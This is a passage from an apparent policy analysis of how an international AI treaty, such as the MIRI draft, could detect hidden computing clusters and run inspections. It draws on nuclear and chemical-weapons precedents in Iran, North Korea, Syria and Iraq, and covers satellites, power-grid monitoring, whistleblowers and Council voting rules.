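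The IAEA buys commercial satellite images. Its analysts compare pictures of the same place over time and look for new buildings, fresh earthworks or unusual traffic. They also study trade. States that have accepted the Additional Protocol report their exports of specialised nuclear equipment, and the agency can ask the buyer's government to confirm that the goods arrived. In 2004, after investigators exposed A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had sold enrichment technology to several countries, the agency set up a unit to analyse nuclear trade. The agency also asks manufacturers to pass on suspicious enquiries.

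The most sensitive leads come from governments. The IAEA's Statute invites members to share any information they think would help, and some have supplied satellite images and stolen documents. The agency has no spies and cannot always check how a government obtained its material, but it can test whether the material fits what its inspectors find.

### Iran's undeclared sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel gave the agency material from it. That September the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had stored nuclear equipment at Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran. Satellite images had shown shipping containers there, but Iran removed them during 2018. Inspectors arrived in February 2019 and took environmental samples by wiping surfaces to collect dust. Laboratories found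 particles of processed uranium in the samples, although Iran had never declared any at the site.

The agency also wanted to see two older sites, Varamin and Marivan. Iran kept inspectors out for months. When they sampled both sites in August and September 2020, they again found processed uranium. In a May 2025 report, the Director General concluded that the three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of its work used undeclared material. The agency believed that Varamin had been a pilot plant for processing uranium, that Iran had prepared Marivan for tests with explosives, and that Turquzabad had later stored what was left. It could not say where the material had gone. The Board considered these findings in June 2025.

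Iran complained throughout that the case rested on forgeries supplied by Israel, an enemy that has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and said it had no duty to answer questions based on them. It also suggested that saboteurs might have planted the uranium.

Iran had reason to distrust the documents, because Israel wanted a particular outcome and outsiders could not trace how each paper had reached the agency. This objection is much weaker for the dust samples, which the agency's own inspectors collected. They used Israel's information to decide where to go, but their finding rested partly on evidence that did not depend on Israel's honesty. Even so, the samples did not settle everything. Iran said the particles at Marivan might have come from a mine that another country had once operated there, and in 2023 the agency accepted this as possible and dropped its questions about them.

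Work at Varamin and Marivan had ended around 2003, so the uranium had remained detectable for about seventeen years. A training run leaves no comparable residue. Once the operator has wiped the disks and moved the chips, even inspectors with an excellent tip may find only an empty room with a large electricity supply.

### How visible a hidden data centre is

AI chips have to be bought, and running them takes a building, power and cooling. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, argues that this makes large-scale computing easier to monitor than data or algorithms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how quickly that advantage disappears as the site gets smaller.

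| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer could see | Prospects if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers beside a fairly small building | Satellites should usually find it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Doubtful |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Satellites are no help |

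The best clue is an unusual amount of cooling for a building's size. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. Evidence that software can spot such sites is limited but encouraging. An image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their threshold is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

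Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centres than small ones. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, few enough to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much.

A state that wants to hide a data centre can do much better than these figures imply. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could then rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for heat in infrared images, but doubt that current methods would find an underwater data centre if its owners kept the secret well. A hidden site also doesn't have to use the public grid. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more. They also cite an estimate that the work chips do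 per watt grows 1.6-fold each year, so the same computing would need about a quarter of the power after three years.

Sales records avoid some of these problems, because every chip has a buyer wherever it ends up. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could find the owners of much of the rest, leaving around a million chips without a known owner. The gaps arise largely among middlemen. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that American rules already require exporters to trace who finally uses a chip, but that weak enforcement among resellers and distributors still allows chips to be diverted. Baker and colleagues propose that a treaty body could also ask the makers of other specialised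 data-centre equipment whom they supply.

### How much could stay hidden

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal in which the United States and China track down each other's chips and then develop AI slowly under joint supervision. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group expects the two governments to find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 unfound at today's count.

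AI Futures Project's model of secret projects suggests that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This estimate is quoted in a reader's comment on the group's *Plan A*. The group has 80% confidence in the range, but says that its members had different intuitions and remain very uncertain.

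The group is fairly relaxed about the missing chips because, in its scenario, the legal projects keep advancing. In their summary of an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep up with them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach a runaway acceleration in AI research.

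Those arguments are weaker under a moratorium, because if every legal project stands still, even a slow secret project eventually gets ahead. About 20,000 chips, or 0.1% of today's total, could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 14 hours if they perform like H100s at 8-bit precision. Remote detection could stop a rival from secretly building something on the scale of today's largest data centres, but it could not by itself enforce a limit as low as MIRI's.

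### Searching the power grid

Small clusters might still show up in electricity records if inspectors have good enough data. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) tests this for the United States with clusters of 16 H100s, the largest that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered. Parshall calls them "islands" because a developer could train one model across many of them, with each working separately for a while before they exchange results.

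An island draws about 26 kW including cooling, as much as twenty American households, so it would stand out in a home. In a business, the clue is the load factor, average consumption divided by peak consumption. Shops and offices have a load factor of about 0.5 because they close at night, while a training run runs around the clock and has one close to 1. In one sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kW on average, only six had a typical load factor above 0.9, few enough that inspectors could visit every such building.

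Utilities already use a similar method to find stolen electricity. In British Columbia, cannabis growers at some 4,000 sites were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. The power company looked for gaps between the electricity entering each part of its network and the amount its customers' meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

A careful violator would put the island behind the meter of a larger business. Parshall assumes that the host must use at least five times as much power as the island, or someone would notice the increase, and counts about 235,000 suitable sites. Inspectors would then have to visit hosts at random. If N is the number of possible hosts, k the number that hide an island and n the number inspected, then

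chance of finding at least one island ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Parshall calculates that a training run of 10^26 FLOP in two years would need 131 islands. Inspectors would need to make about 2,650 visits a year to have a 95% chance of finding one. The American workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 visits a year. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 islands, and inspectors would need to make 24,000 visits a year for the same chance.

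Inspectors would need far more visits at the MIRI draft's own limit of 10^24 operations. On Parshall's assumptions, one island performs about 8 × 10^23 operations in two years, so two are enough for a run of that size. The same formula then gives about 91,000 visits a year, and inspectors would search more than three-quarters of all possible hosts. A violator could instead finish the run in a week with 131 islands. At 2,650 visits a year, inspectors would reach about 50 hosts in that week and have a 3% chance of finding an island, although they might still find the equipment before or afterwards.

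Parshall also assumes that every visit to a guilty site succeeds, that nobody generates power off the grid, and that inspectors can trust the meters. The last assumption is reasonable when a government is looking for a private company that has broken the law, but not when the government itself is the suspect, because it can order the utility to falsify the records. A treaty body would need its own meters on the grid, and no state has agreed to anything like that.

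### Intelligence sharing under the MIRI draft

Article X of the MIRI draft deals with information that does not come from declarations. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the secretariat an intelligence service, which they say would be unprecedented. They think states will watch each other anyway, since each would see a secret superintelligence project as a threat to its own security. Under the draft, each party therefore promises not to interfere with the others' national technical means, such as satellites, or impede them through deliberate concealment.

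Scher and colleagues took this wording from the 1972 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on anti-missile defences. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found such promises only in bilateral treaties, but Scher and colleagues point to similar language in Article IV of the test-ban treaty. That treaty is therefore a multilateral precedent, though it has not yet entered into force.

The ban on concealment could be useful even if inspectors never prove what a hidden cluster computed. They could show that someone had buried its cooling plant or disguised its power lines, and that alone would be a violation. But data centres have roofs for ordinary reasons, so the parties would have to agree on what counts as concealment. They would also have to decide whether hacking is a protected method. The draft protects only methods consistent with "generally recognized principles of international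 law", and governments disagree about whether breaking into another state's computers is.

The secretariat must also give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, without filtering it. This reassures each of them that the body is not keeping secrets for the other, but it would discourage everyone from supplying intelligence. If Japan had an informant inside a Chinese laboratory and told the secretariat what it had learned, the secretariat would have to tell Beijing, and Chinese investigators could start working out who knew. Japan would do better to tell Washington privately, and Washington would have the same reason not to tell the secretariat.

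When a state shares intelligence, the target may learn which satellite was overhead or which official has been talking, and hide more carefully next time. Governments have still shared intelligence with the IAEA, because inspectors can lawfully enter buildings that spies cannot, and because other countries are more likely to believe an international body than a government with a stake in the outcome. Israel's accusation about Turquzabad, for example, carried more weight after inspectors found uranium there. A government can also limit what it reveals by giving inspectors a location without saying how it learned of it. The inspectors can then gather evidence that they can show to everyone.

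That method depends on the secretariat keeping the lead secret until inspectors are ready. Intelligence services normally insist on a "third party rule", under which the recipient may not pass information on without the supplier's consent. Scher and colleagues recommend such practices as a model for handling secrets, but the duty to tell Washington and Beijing everything contradicts these practices. *Article X* of a sister draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same provisions on intelligence but omits this duty. As a compromise, the parties could share all declarations and monitoring data automatically but let each supplier of intelligence decide who may see what it provides.

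### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project can report things that satellites cannot see, such as the purpose of a piece of software, and a large project needs many such people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a training run spread over tens of thousands of small sites would need technicians to visit every one, and that the organisers could never be sure that all of them were loyal. Parshall's figures support this for the largest runs, since 10^27 FLOP would take 33,838 islands within the draft's limits on chips and memory. But two islands are enough for 10^24 FLOP, and together they would need only about two repair visits a year, which one loyal technician could handle.

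Article X protects anyone who reports a violation in good faith, including employees, contractors, officials and suppliers. It also protects relatives who are at risk. Parties must prevent dismissal, prosecution, threats and other retaliation. Secrecy agreements cannot stop anyone from reporting, and a state that mistreats a whistleblower violates the treaty. Informants can report anonymously, and parties offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and safe passage. Scher and colleagues also considered cash rewards, but noted that some governments might see these as payment for betraying one's country.

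The secretariat's duty to withhold nothing from the United States and China also conflicts with its duty to protect informants. The draft allows it to reveal an informant's identity only when strictly necessary, but does not specify which rule prevails. An engineer on a secret project in either country would want to know this before writing to the secretariat. Even a report without a name could identify its source if it contains details that only a few people knew.

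Existing law gives AI company staff much less protection. Scher and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act extends general whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it. The underlying directive forbids retaliation and covers contractors as well as employees, but it leaves national rules on classified information in place. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees of leading developers whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks. They may report catastrophic dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. An electrician who wired an undeclared cluster would not be in that group, and the law does not mention international inspectors.

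Neither law was written for a government that breaks a treaty in secret. The government would probably classify the project, and an employee who took evidence of it to foreign inspectors could face prosecution for espionage. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who described Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent eighteen years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him in Rome. The nuclear treaties themselves do not protect informants.

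Article X's asylum provision would help most in such a case, and it has precedents. A 1949 American law lets the CIA bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Both laws served American interests, whereas the MIRI draft would require the United States to shelter people who exposed American violations, or at least let them leave for a country that would. Scher and colleagues also think that governments may need to supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention, because someone who faces prosecution for revealing AI secrets may not qualify as a refugee under it.

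## Inspections of suspected sites: who can order them and how fast

A treaty body can learn which building to visit from a satellite picture or an engineer's tip, but it still needs a right to enter. Treaties differ on who can request an inspection, who must approve it and how much warning the suspected state gets. Warning matters more for computing than for uranium, because a forbidden training run can finish in days and its operator can then wipe the disks.

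The table compares four procedures from existing treaties with the one in the MIRI draft.

| Procedure | Who can start it | Who must agree | Time before inspectors get in | Limit on visits | If the state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear special inspection | The IAEA | The state itself, though the Board can press it in urgent cases | No deadline | None | The Board may report the state to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify peaceful use |
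| Nuclear complementary access | The IAEA | Nobody, once the state has accepted the Additional Protocol | 24 hours, or two hours for some visits at declared sites | No fixed number | The agency can ask for a special inspection |
| Chemical challenge inspection | Any party | Nobody, unless three-quarters of the Council votes to stop it | At least 12 hours' notice, then up to 108 hours after arrival | None | The state breaches the convention |
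| Test-ban inspection (treaty not in force) | Any party | 30 of the Council's 51 members | The team arrives in the country within six days of the request | One at a time | The state breaches the treaty |
| MIRI draft, November 2025 | Any party, or the Council itself | Every member of the Council | 24 hours after the Council decides | 20 a year in each country | The state breaches the agreement, but the Council must agree on any finding |

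### Special inspections and complementary access

On a routine visit, nuclear inspectors may enter only agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. Paragraph 73 of the IAEA's model agreement lets the agency request wider access through a special inspection when it considers the state's information and explanations "not adequate" for it to do its job. No other government has to make an accusation. But under paragraph 77, the agency must first consult the state, and inspectors may enter additional places only "in agreement with the State".

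If the two cannot agree, the state can ask the Board to consider the matter, and either side can demand arbitration. Each side has 30 days to name an arbitrator, and those two arbitrators then have 30 days to choose a third, so an obstructive state could keep the tribunal from forming for two months. Under paragraph 18, however, if the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent", it can call on the state to grant it without delay, even during arbitration.

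States that have accepted the Additional Protocol must also give inspectors "complementary access", which is much faster. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017) reports that the agency can ask to visit any location it specifies at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for some visits within declared sites. Inspectors may use this access to check that a place holds no undeclared material or to resolve a question about the state's declaration, and they can take samples by wiping surfaces. The visits do not require a Board vote. Because inspectors make them routinely, a request need not imply an accusation.

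However, the Protocol is voluntary, so a state that expects to cheat can decline to sign it. By October 2017, it was in force for 129 countries. If a state that has signed refuses a visit, the agency's next step is to call for a special inspection, which involves consultation.

### North Korea, 1992 and 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and inspectors began work that summer. North Korea declared a small reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory" beside it. The laboratory was a large plant for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The government told the agency that it had extracted less than 100 grams of plutonium, in one campaign, from a few dozen damaged fuel elements.

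Inspectors sampled North Korea's plutonium and wiped the sealed cabinets in which technicians had handled it. Laboratories can work out when plutonium was separated by measuring the americium in it, because separation removes americium and one form of plutonium then slowly decays into more. The results pointed to several rounds of separation, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), so North Korea might have had much more plutonium than it had declared.

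The United States believed that operators had unloaded up to a full reactor core in 1989 and extracted plutonium from it. It gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant that looked like disguised stores for radioactive waste. Waste from the extraction would have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium the plant had produced. Board members were "stunned to silence" when the secretariat showed them the images.

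North Korea refused access to both structures, saying they were military facilities unconnected to the plant. In February 1993 Hans Blix, the agency's head, formally requested a special inspection. After another refusal, the Board used paragraph 18 for the first time and demanded access without delay. North Korea refused again, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April the Board found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but could not force it to. Negotiations between North Korea and the United States then led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, which froze the Yongbyon facilities under the agency's supervision.

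Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the agency did its part by detecting, investigating and reporting the violation. That seems fair, but the special inspection failed, and the agency could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had. This was despite favourable circumstances. The suspicious structures stood close to declared plants, where inspectors were already working and could take samples, and evidence in radioactive waste lasts for decades. An AI inspector delayed for two months by the same kind of dispute would probably find nothing left to examine.

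The North Korean episode also led governments to see special inspections as confrontational. The only earlier one had taken place in Romania in 1992, when the new government invited inspectors to clear up what the fallen dictatorship had done. After North Korea, special inspections seemed like something a Director General should attempt only with a compelling case, even though they are meant to find out whether there is a case. For example, at least one government had suspected Iraq's secret enrichment site at Tarmiya before the 1991 war. Even if that government had told the agency, Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that inspectors could have acted on the tip without much stronger evidence.

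### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria that appeared to be an undeclared nuclear reactor. Inspectors later found man-made uranium particles of a type not in Syria's declared stock. They asked for the building's plans and for access to three other sites that intelligence and purchasing records seemed to link to it. These requests relied on voluntary cooperation, so the investigation stalled when Syria refused.

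*The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria* (Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt, 2009) argued that the agency should make its requests binding. Goldschmidt had previously run the agency's safeguards department. If Syria refused a special inspection, they wrote, the Board could find it in non-compliance because the agency could not verify that all of Syria's nuclear material was in peaceful use. They suggested ways to make this less alarming than it had been in 1993. The Board could delay the referral to the Security Council or send it "for information purposes only", and Council members could promise Syria no sanctions if it cooperated fully, even if the building proved to have been a reactor.

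Acton and colleagues also worried that if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) did not request a special inspection in Syria, which they saw as a clear case for one, future suspects could cite Syria when they objected to an inspection. The IAEA's head at the time had said that "people and countries are innocent until proven guilty". Acton and colleagues replied that a state, unlike a person suspected by the police, can prevent anyone from proving its guilt by keeping investigators out.

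The agency never requested a special inspection, but in June 2011 the Board still found Syria in non-compliance for building a reactor without declaring it. The finding came almost four years after the bombing, and the purpose of the other three sites remained unresolved.

Daniel Joyner, who also disputes the agency's right to search for undeclared material, answered the three in Arms Control Law's *An IAEA Special Inspection of Parchin?*. He wrote it in 2013, when American officials were considering a special inspection of the Iranian military site. Joyner argues that a special inspection is only a request. Under paragraph 77, access depends on the state's agreement, and a disagreement goes to dispute settlement. Even in an urgent case, the Board can only "call upon" the state to act, which Joyner says international lawyers understand as an exhortation. He concludes that a state that refuses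 breaks no rule and gives the Board no grounds for a finding of non-compliance.

The wording of paragraph 77 supports Joyner, but he leaves out paragraph 19, on which Acton and colleagues were relying. It allows the Board to report a state to the Security Council if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has been diverted to weapons. The Board does not have to show that the refusal was itself a violation, and paragraph 22 bars the state from taking such a finding to arbitration. Even if a state may lawfully refuse a special inspection, the Board can still report it on this ground. An AI treaty could avoid this dispute by including both an express duty to admit inspectors and a counterpart to paragraph 19.

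Joyner also argues that the agency's mandate covers only nuclear material, while the suspicions about the Iranian site concerned tests with conventional explosives. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have the same difficulty with restricted research if their mandate covered only chips, because such research can take place in an office that contains none. The MIRI draft allows inspections on "credible information about dangerous AI activities", which is broad enough to include such an office.

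### Votes to stop an inspection and votes to start one

The chemical convention gives the suspected state far less power to resist an inspection. Under Article IX, any party can request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The Director-General must tell the suspected state at least 12 hours before inspectors arrive in the country. The Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if three-quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

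Under the *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Centre for International Law, 1996), an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 Council members vote for it within 96 hours of the request. The accuser and the accused may speak but not vote.

Abstaining helps the accuser under the chemical weapons treaty and the accused under the test-ban treaty. The chemical weapons treaty's Council has 41 members, and 31 must vote against an inspection to stop it. If the accuser and the accused both sit on the Council, the other 39 can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them don't oppose it. The test-ban treaty's Council has 51 members. In the same situation, 49 could vote, and 30 of them would have to support the inspection. Many governments would probably rather abstain than offend a powerful state, so the voting rule could decide whether an inspection takes place.

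A test-ban inspection is harder to stop once it has begun. The team reports within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of the whole Council votes to end it. An inspection can last 60 days, and the Council can add up to 70 more.

The two treaties also differ on the evidence a state must present to request an inspection. The chemical convention requires only "all appropriate information" behind the concern. A test-ban request must be based on data from the monitoring network, technical information from states' own satellites and sensors, or both, so an informant's report would not be enough. That rule makes sense for explosions, which seismic stations record, but an AI treaty would depend heavily on whistleblowers, and the same rule would bar requests based only on their reports.

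Both treaties try to discourage frivolous accusations. After a chemical inspection, the Council considers whether the accuser abused its right to request one and whether it should bear some of the cost. Under the treaty text published by the CTBTO, the test-ban Council can also suspend an abuser's rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council.

The inspection timetables in the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties would be too slow for AI. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, a state has up to 108 hours after the inspection team arrives in the country to give it access to the suspected site, or five days including the minimum notice before arrival. Under the test-ban treaty, the suspected state learns of the request within six hours and the team arrives within six days. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete two training runs of 10^24 FLOP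 in either period.

### Why no state has requested a chemical challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although it is the strongest right of entry in any multilateral treaty considered here. Bertha (2021), in *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the OPCW has held many practice inspections with its members and keeps trained staff ready, but that no member had asked for a real one in almost a quarter of a century. The obstacle is that a government must first formally accuse another. The voting rule cannot explain the lack of requests, since a request would be very hard to vote down.

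A state that suspects a violation has several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. It may have to reveal intelligence to support the request. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect will claim vindication and the accuser may have to answer for abusing the process. Challenging a well-connected state also creates trouble with its allies, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not used formal challenges when the violator has a great-power patron. Governments have sometimes used other routes, as when they set up special investigations outside the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures after chemical attacks in Syria.

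Greengarden (2019), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that despite these reasons, the American-led coalition should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

Disuse also makes the next request harder. Bertha points out that the longer states wait to request the first challenge inspection, the more attention it will attract and the more people will expect of it. If inspectors failed to reach a clear conclusion, the procedure would lose credibility. Acton and colleagues feared the same for nuclear special inspections.

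The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, though nobody could observe this. But a threat that no government will carry out should deter less each year. An AI treaty might do better to make short-notice visits routine, as complementary access does, for example by requiring every party to host a few each year whether or not anyone suspects it of a violation. An inspection based on suspicion would then stand out less, and the inspectors would be more practiced.

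### Three inspections or seven

States that accept inspections in principle may still disagree about how many to allow. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that in early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union also had to consider that inspectors might spy.

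Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Seismology could not have supplied either one. Suppose that a country has 100 ambiguous tremors a year, that ten of them are secret tests, and that inspectors choose at random which tremors to investigate. Three visits would give them a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would give them a 53% chance. Better instruments can reduce the number of ambiguous tremors, but a government must still decide whether a 53% chance of catching a cheat is enough and how much spying it should tolerate in return.

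The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording, as well as whether to allow three or seven inspections. They gave up on a complete ban and that year signed a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection. AI negotiators could similarly ban only very large training runs, which are comparatively easy to detect, and exempt small clusters. Such a treaty would be easier to verify than the MIRI draft, but algorithmic progress would weaken it sooner.

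Under the later test-ban treaty, no state has to accept two inspections at once, but there is no annual limit. If inspections ran back to back and each lasted the full 60 days, a state would host about six a year, which is between the Soviet and American positions of 1963.

### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any party can request one. The Executive Council can also propose one based on analysis by the secretariat's information division, so a state does not always have to make the accusation. The Council may then ask for more information, approve the inspection or drop the matter. Once it calls for an inspection, the state where the site is located must open it within 24 hours. In the meantime, others may watch the site, and officials from a party may search people and vehicles that leave.

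The searches would help keep the hardware in place. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 standard servers, which weigh around 160 tonnes and would be hard to get past a checkpoint. But 24 hours would give the staff inside ample time to delete logs, code and the model itself. Inspectors could probably show that an undeclared cluster existed, which would already be a violation, but they might never learn what it had computed.

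The 24-hour period is also the shortest part of the process. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, whereas the Council under the chemical weapons treaty has 12 hours and the one under the test-ban treaty has 96. If the suspected state sits on the Council, it learns of the request at once and has more time to remove evidence with each day of discussion. A fixed deadline would be easy to add, as would a rule that monitoring of the site begins when a party files the request rather than when the Council approves it.

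The draft also requires both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. Nuclear safeguards have a milder rule. A state can object to a proposed inspector, and the agency then proposes another, but if repeated refusals impede inspections, the Board takes up the matter. The MIRI draft has no such remedy, so if states may object case by case, one could hold up an inspection that the Council had already approved. The draft does ask the secretariat to maintain lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent such delays if states had to approve enough names in advance and could not withdraw approval during a case.

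The rules on who can inspect also changed. The September 2025 version, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, required inspectors to be officials of the treaty body. The November version refers only to "inspectors", so a team could consist of officials from national governments. Such a team might know more about AI, but the suspect could more easily dismiss its findings as partisan.

Both versions limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side 18 a year, though only at declared sites. Whether 20 is enough depends on how reliable the tips are. If one tip in ten is correct and inspectors recognise every violation they visit, 20 visits have an 88% chance of exposing at least one violation. If only one in a hundred is correct, the chance falls to 18%. The quota is far too small for the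 random searches needed to find hidden 16-chip clusters. A state could also cause inspectors to waste some of their visits by building decoys, such as an ordinary warehouse with far more cooling than it needs.

### Majority or consensus

In the September version of the draft, a majority of the Executive Council could approve a challenge inspection and change the annual limit. The November version requires consensus for both, so a single Council member can block an inspection of itself or an ally. Scher and colleagues cite the chemical convention as their model, but this reverses its most important feature. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council object, and the accused state takes no part in the decision.

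The change makes no difference on the initial Council of two, because a majority of two is both members and each therefore has a veto under either rule. On a Council of seven, four members could order an inspection under the September rule, but any one member could block it under the November rule. Under that rule, each new member would make the Council more representative but would also add a veto, making inspections harder to approve.

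Scher and colleagues have a reasonable political defence for the veto. They write that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests. A government that would never accept foreign inspectors against its will might still accept a treaty with a veto. The United States and China would also still have their own intelligence services, and inspectors at each other's declared sites. But neither of these gets anyone openly into an undeclared building, which is the purpose of a challenge inspection.

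How strongly a veto points to a violation depends on how often innocent states would use one. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that a Chinese site is illegal, and that China would certainly block an inspection if it were. If China would also block half of all requests to inspect innocent sites, to protect military secrets, a veto raises the probability of a violation only to 18%. If it would block just one such request in twenty, the probability rises to 69%. The treaty could make vetoes rarer, and so more informative, by allowing each member only one or two a year, or by requiring a member that uses one to offer other proof, such as a reading of the site's electricity supply.

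A more direct remedy is to take away the accused country's vote, as the chemical and test-ban treaties do. On a Council of two, the accuser would then decide alone. If both sides were excluded, as under the chemical treaty, nobody could object and the inspection would go ahead. Either way, each power could inspect the other on demand up to 20 times a year. New START worked in much the same way at declared sites, and the annual limit would protect both sides from harassment. It would be difficult, however, to get the two governments to extend the arrangement to sites they had never declared, including military ones.

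### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering challenge inspections automatically, so that no government has to accuse another and a suspect's powerful allies have no accuser to pressure. A global monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns in cloud use and any data that operators volunteer. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection.

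This deals well with the problem that has kept the chemical procedure from being used. It would solve the voting problem only if the trigger replaced the vote. If an alarm only went to the MIRI draft's Council, the inspection could be vetoed as before. A hidden site with its own generator and smuggled chips might also trigger nothing, so states and whistleblowers would still need a way to request inspections.

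False alarms could also use up the limited number of inspections. Suppose the network monitors 5,000 sites in one country and wrongly flags 1% of them each year, while two sites are violating the treaty and the network flags both. Inspectors would receive 52 alarms but could follow up only 20 under the MIRI draft's limit. If they chose at random, they would have a 63% chance of inspecting at least one of the two violating sites. If the network wrongly flagged only 0.1%, they would receive about seven alarms and could check them all. Nobody has yet shown that a network could be that accurate when operators are trying to deceive it, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration of the triggers to later work.

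Governments would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept and how many violations to risk missing, much as they did in 1963. But they could set the threshold while negotiating the treaty, before any of them was under suspicion. That should be easier than asking a Council to vote on a named country with 24 hours to decide.

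## What inspectors may examine: samples, records, interviews and protected secrets

Inspectors who get into a building may still learn little if the host decides what they can open, copy or ask. A treaty therefore has to specify which records they may take, whom they may question, and what the host may keep hidden. The teams sent to Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had the widest powers any international inspectors have held.

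### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq, which had just lost the Gulf War, to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and all missiles with a range above 150 km. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest. UNSCOM's inspections ended in 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, worked in Iraq from November 2002 until just before the American-led invasion of March 2003.

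UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) lists the inspection rights that Iraq accepted in May 1991. Inspectors could go to any site, declared or not, without notice. They could copy any record, photograph anything, interview people, fly over the country and send samples abroad for analysis. They also used computer forensics.

With these powers, inspectors soon found evidence that ordinary safeguards had missed. Before the war, IAEA inspectors had visited declared plants while Iraq did secret work in adjacent buildings, as Rosenthal and colleagues recount. In September 1991, an IAEA team found papers on Iraq's nuclear weapon design in Baghdad. The inspectors refused to give the papers back, so Iraqi guards held the team in a car park for four days.

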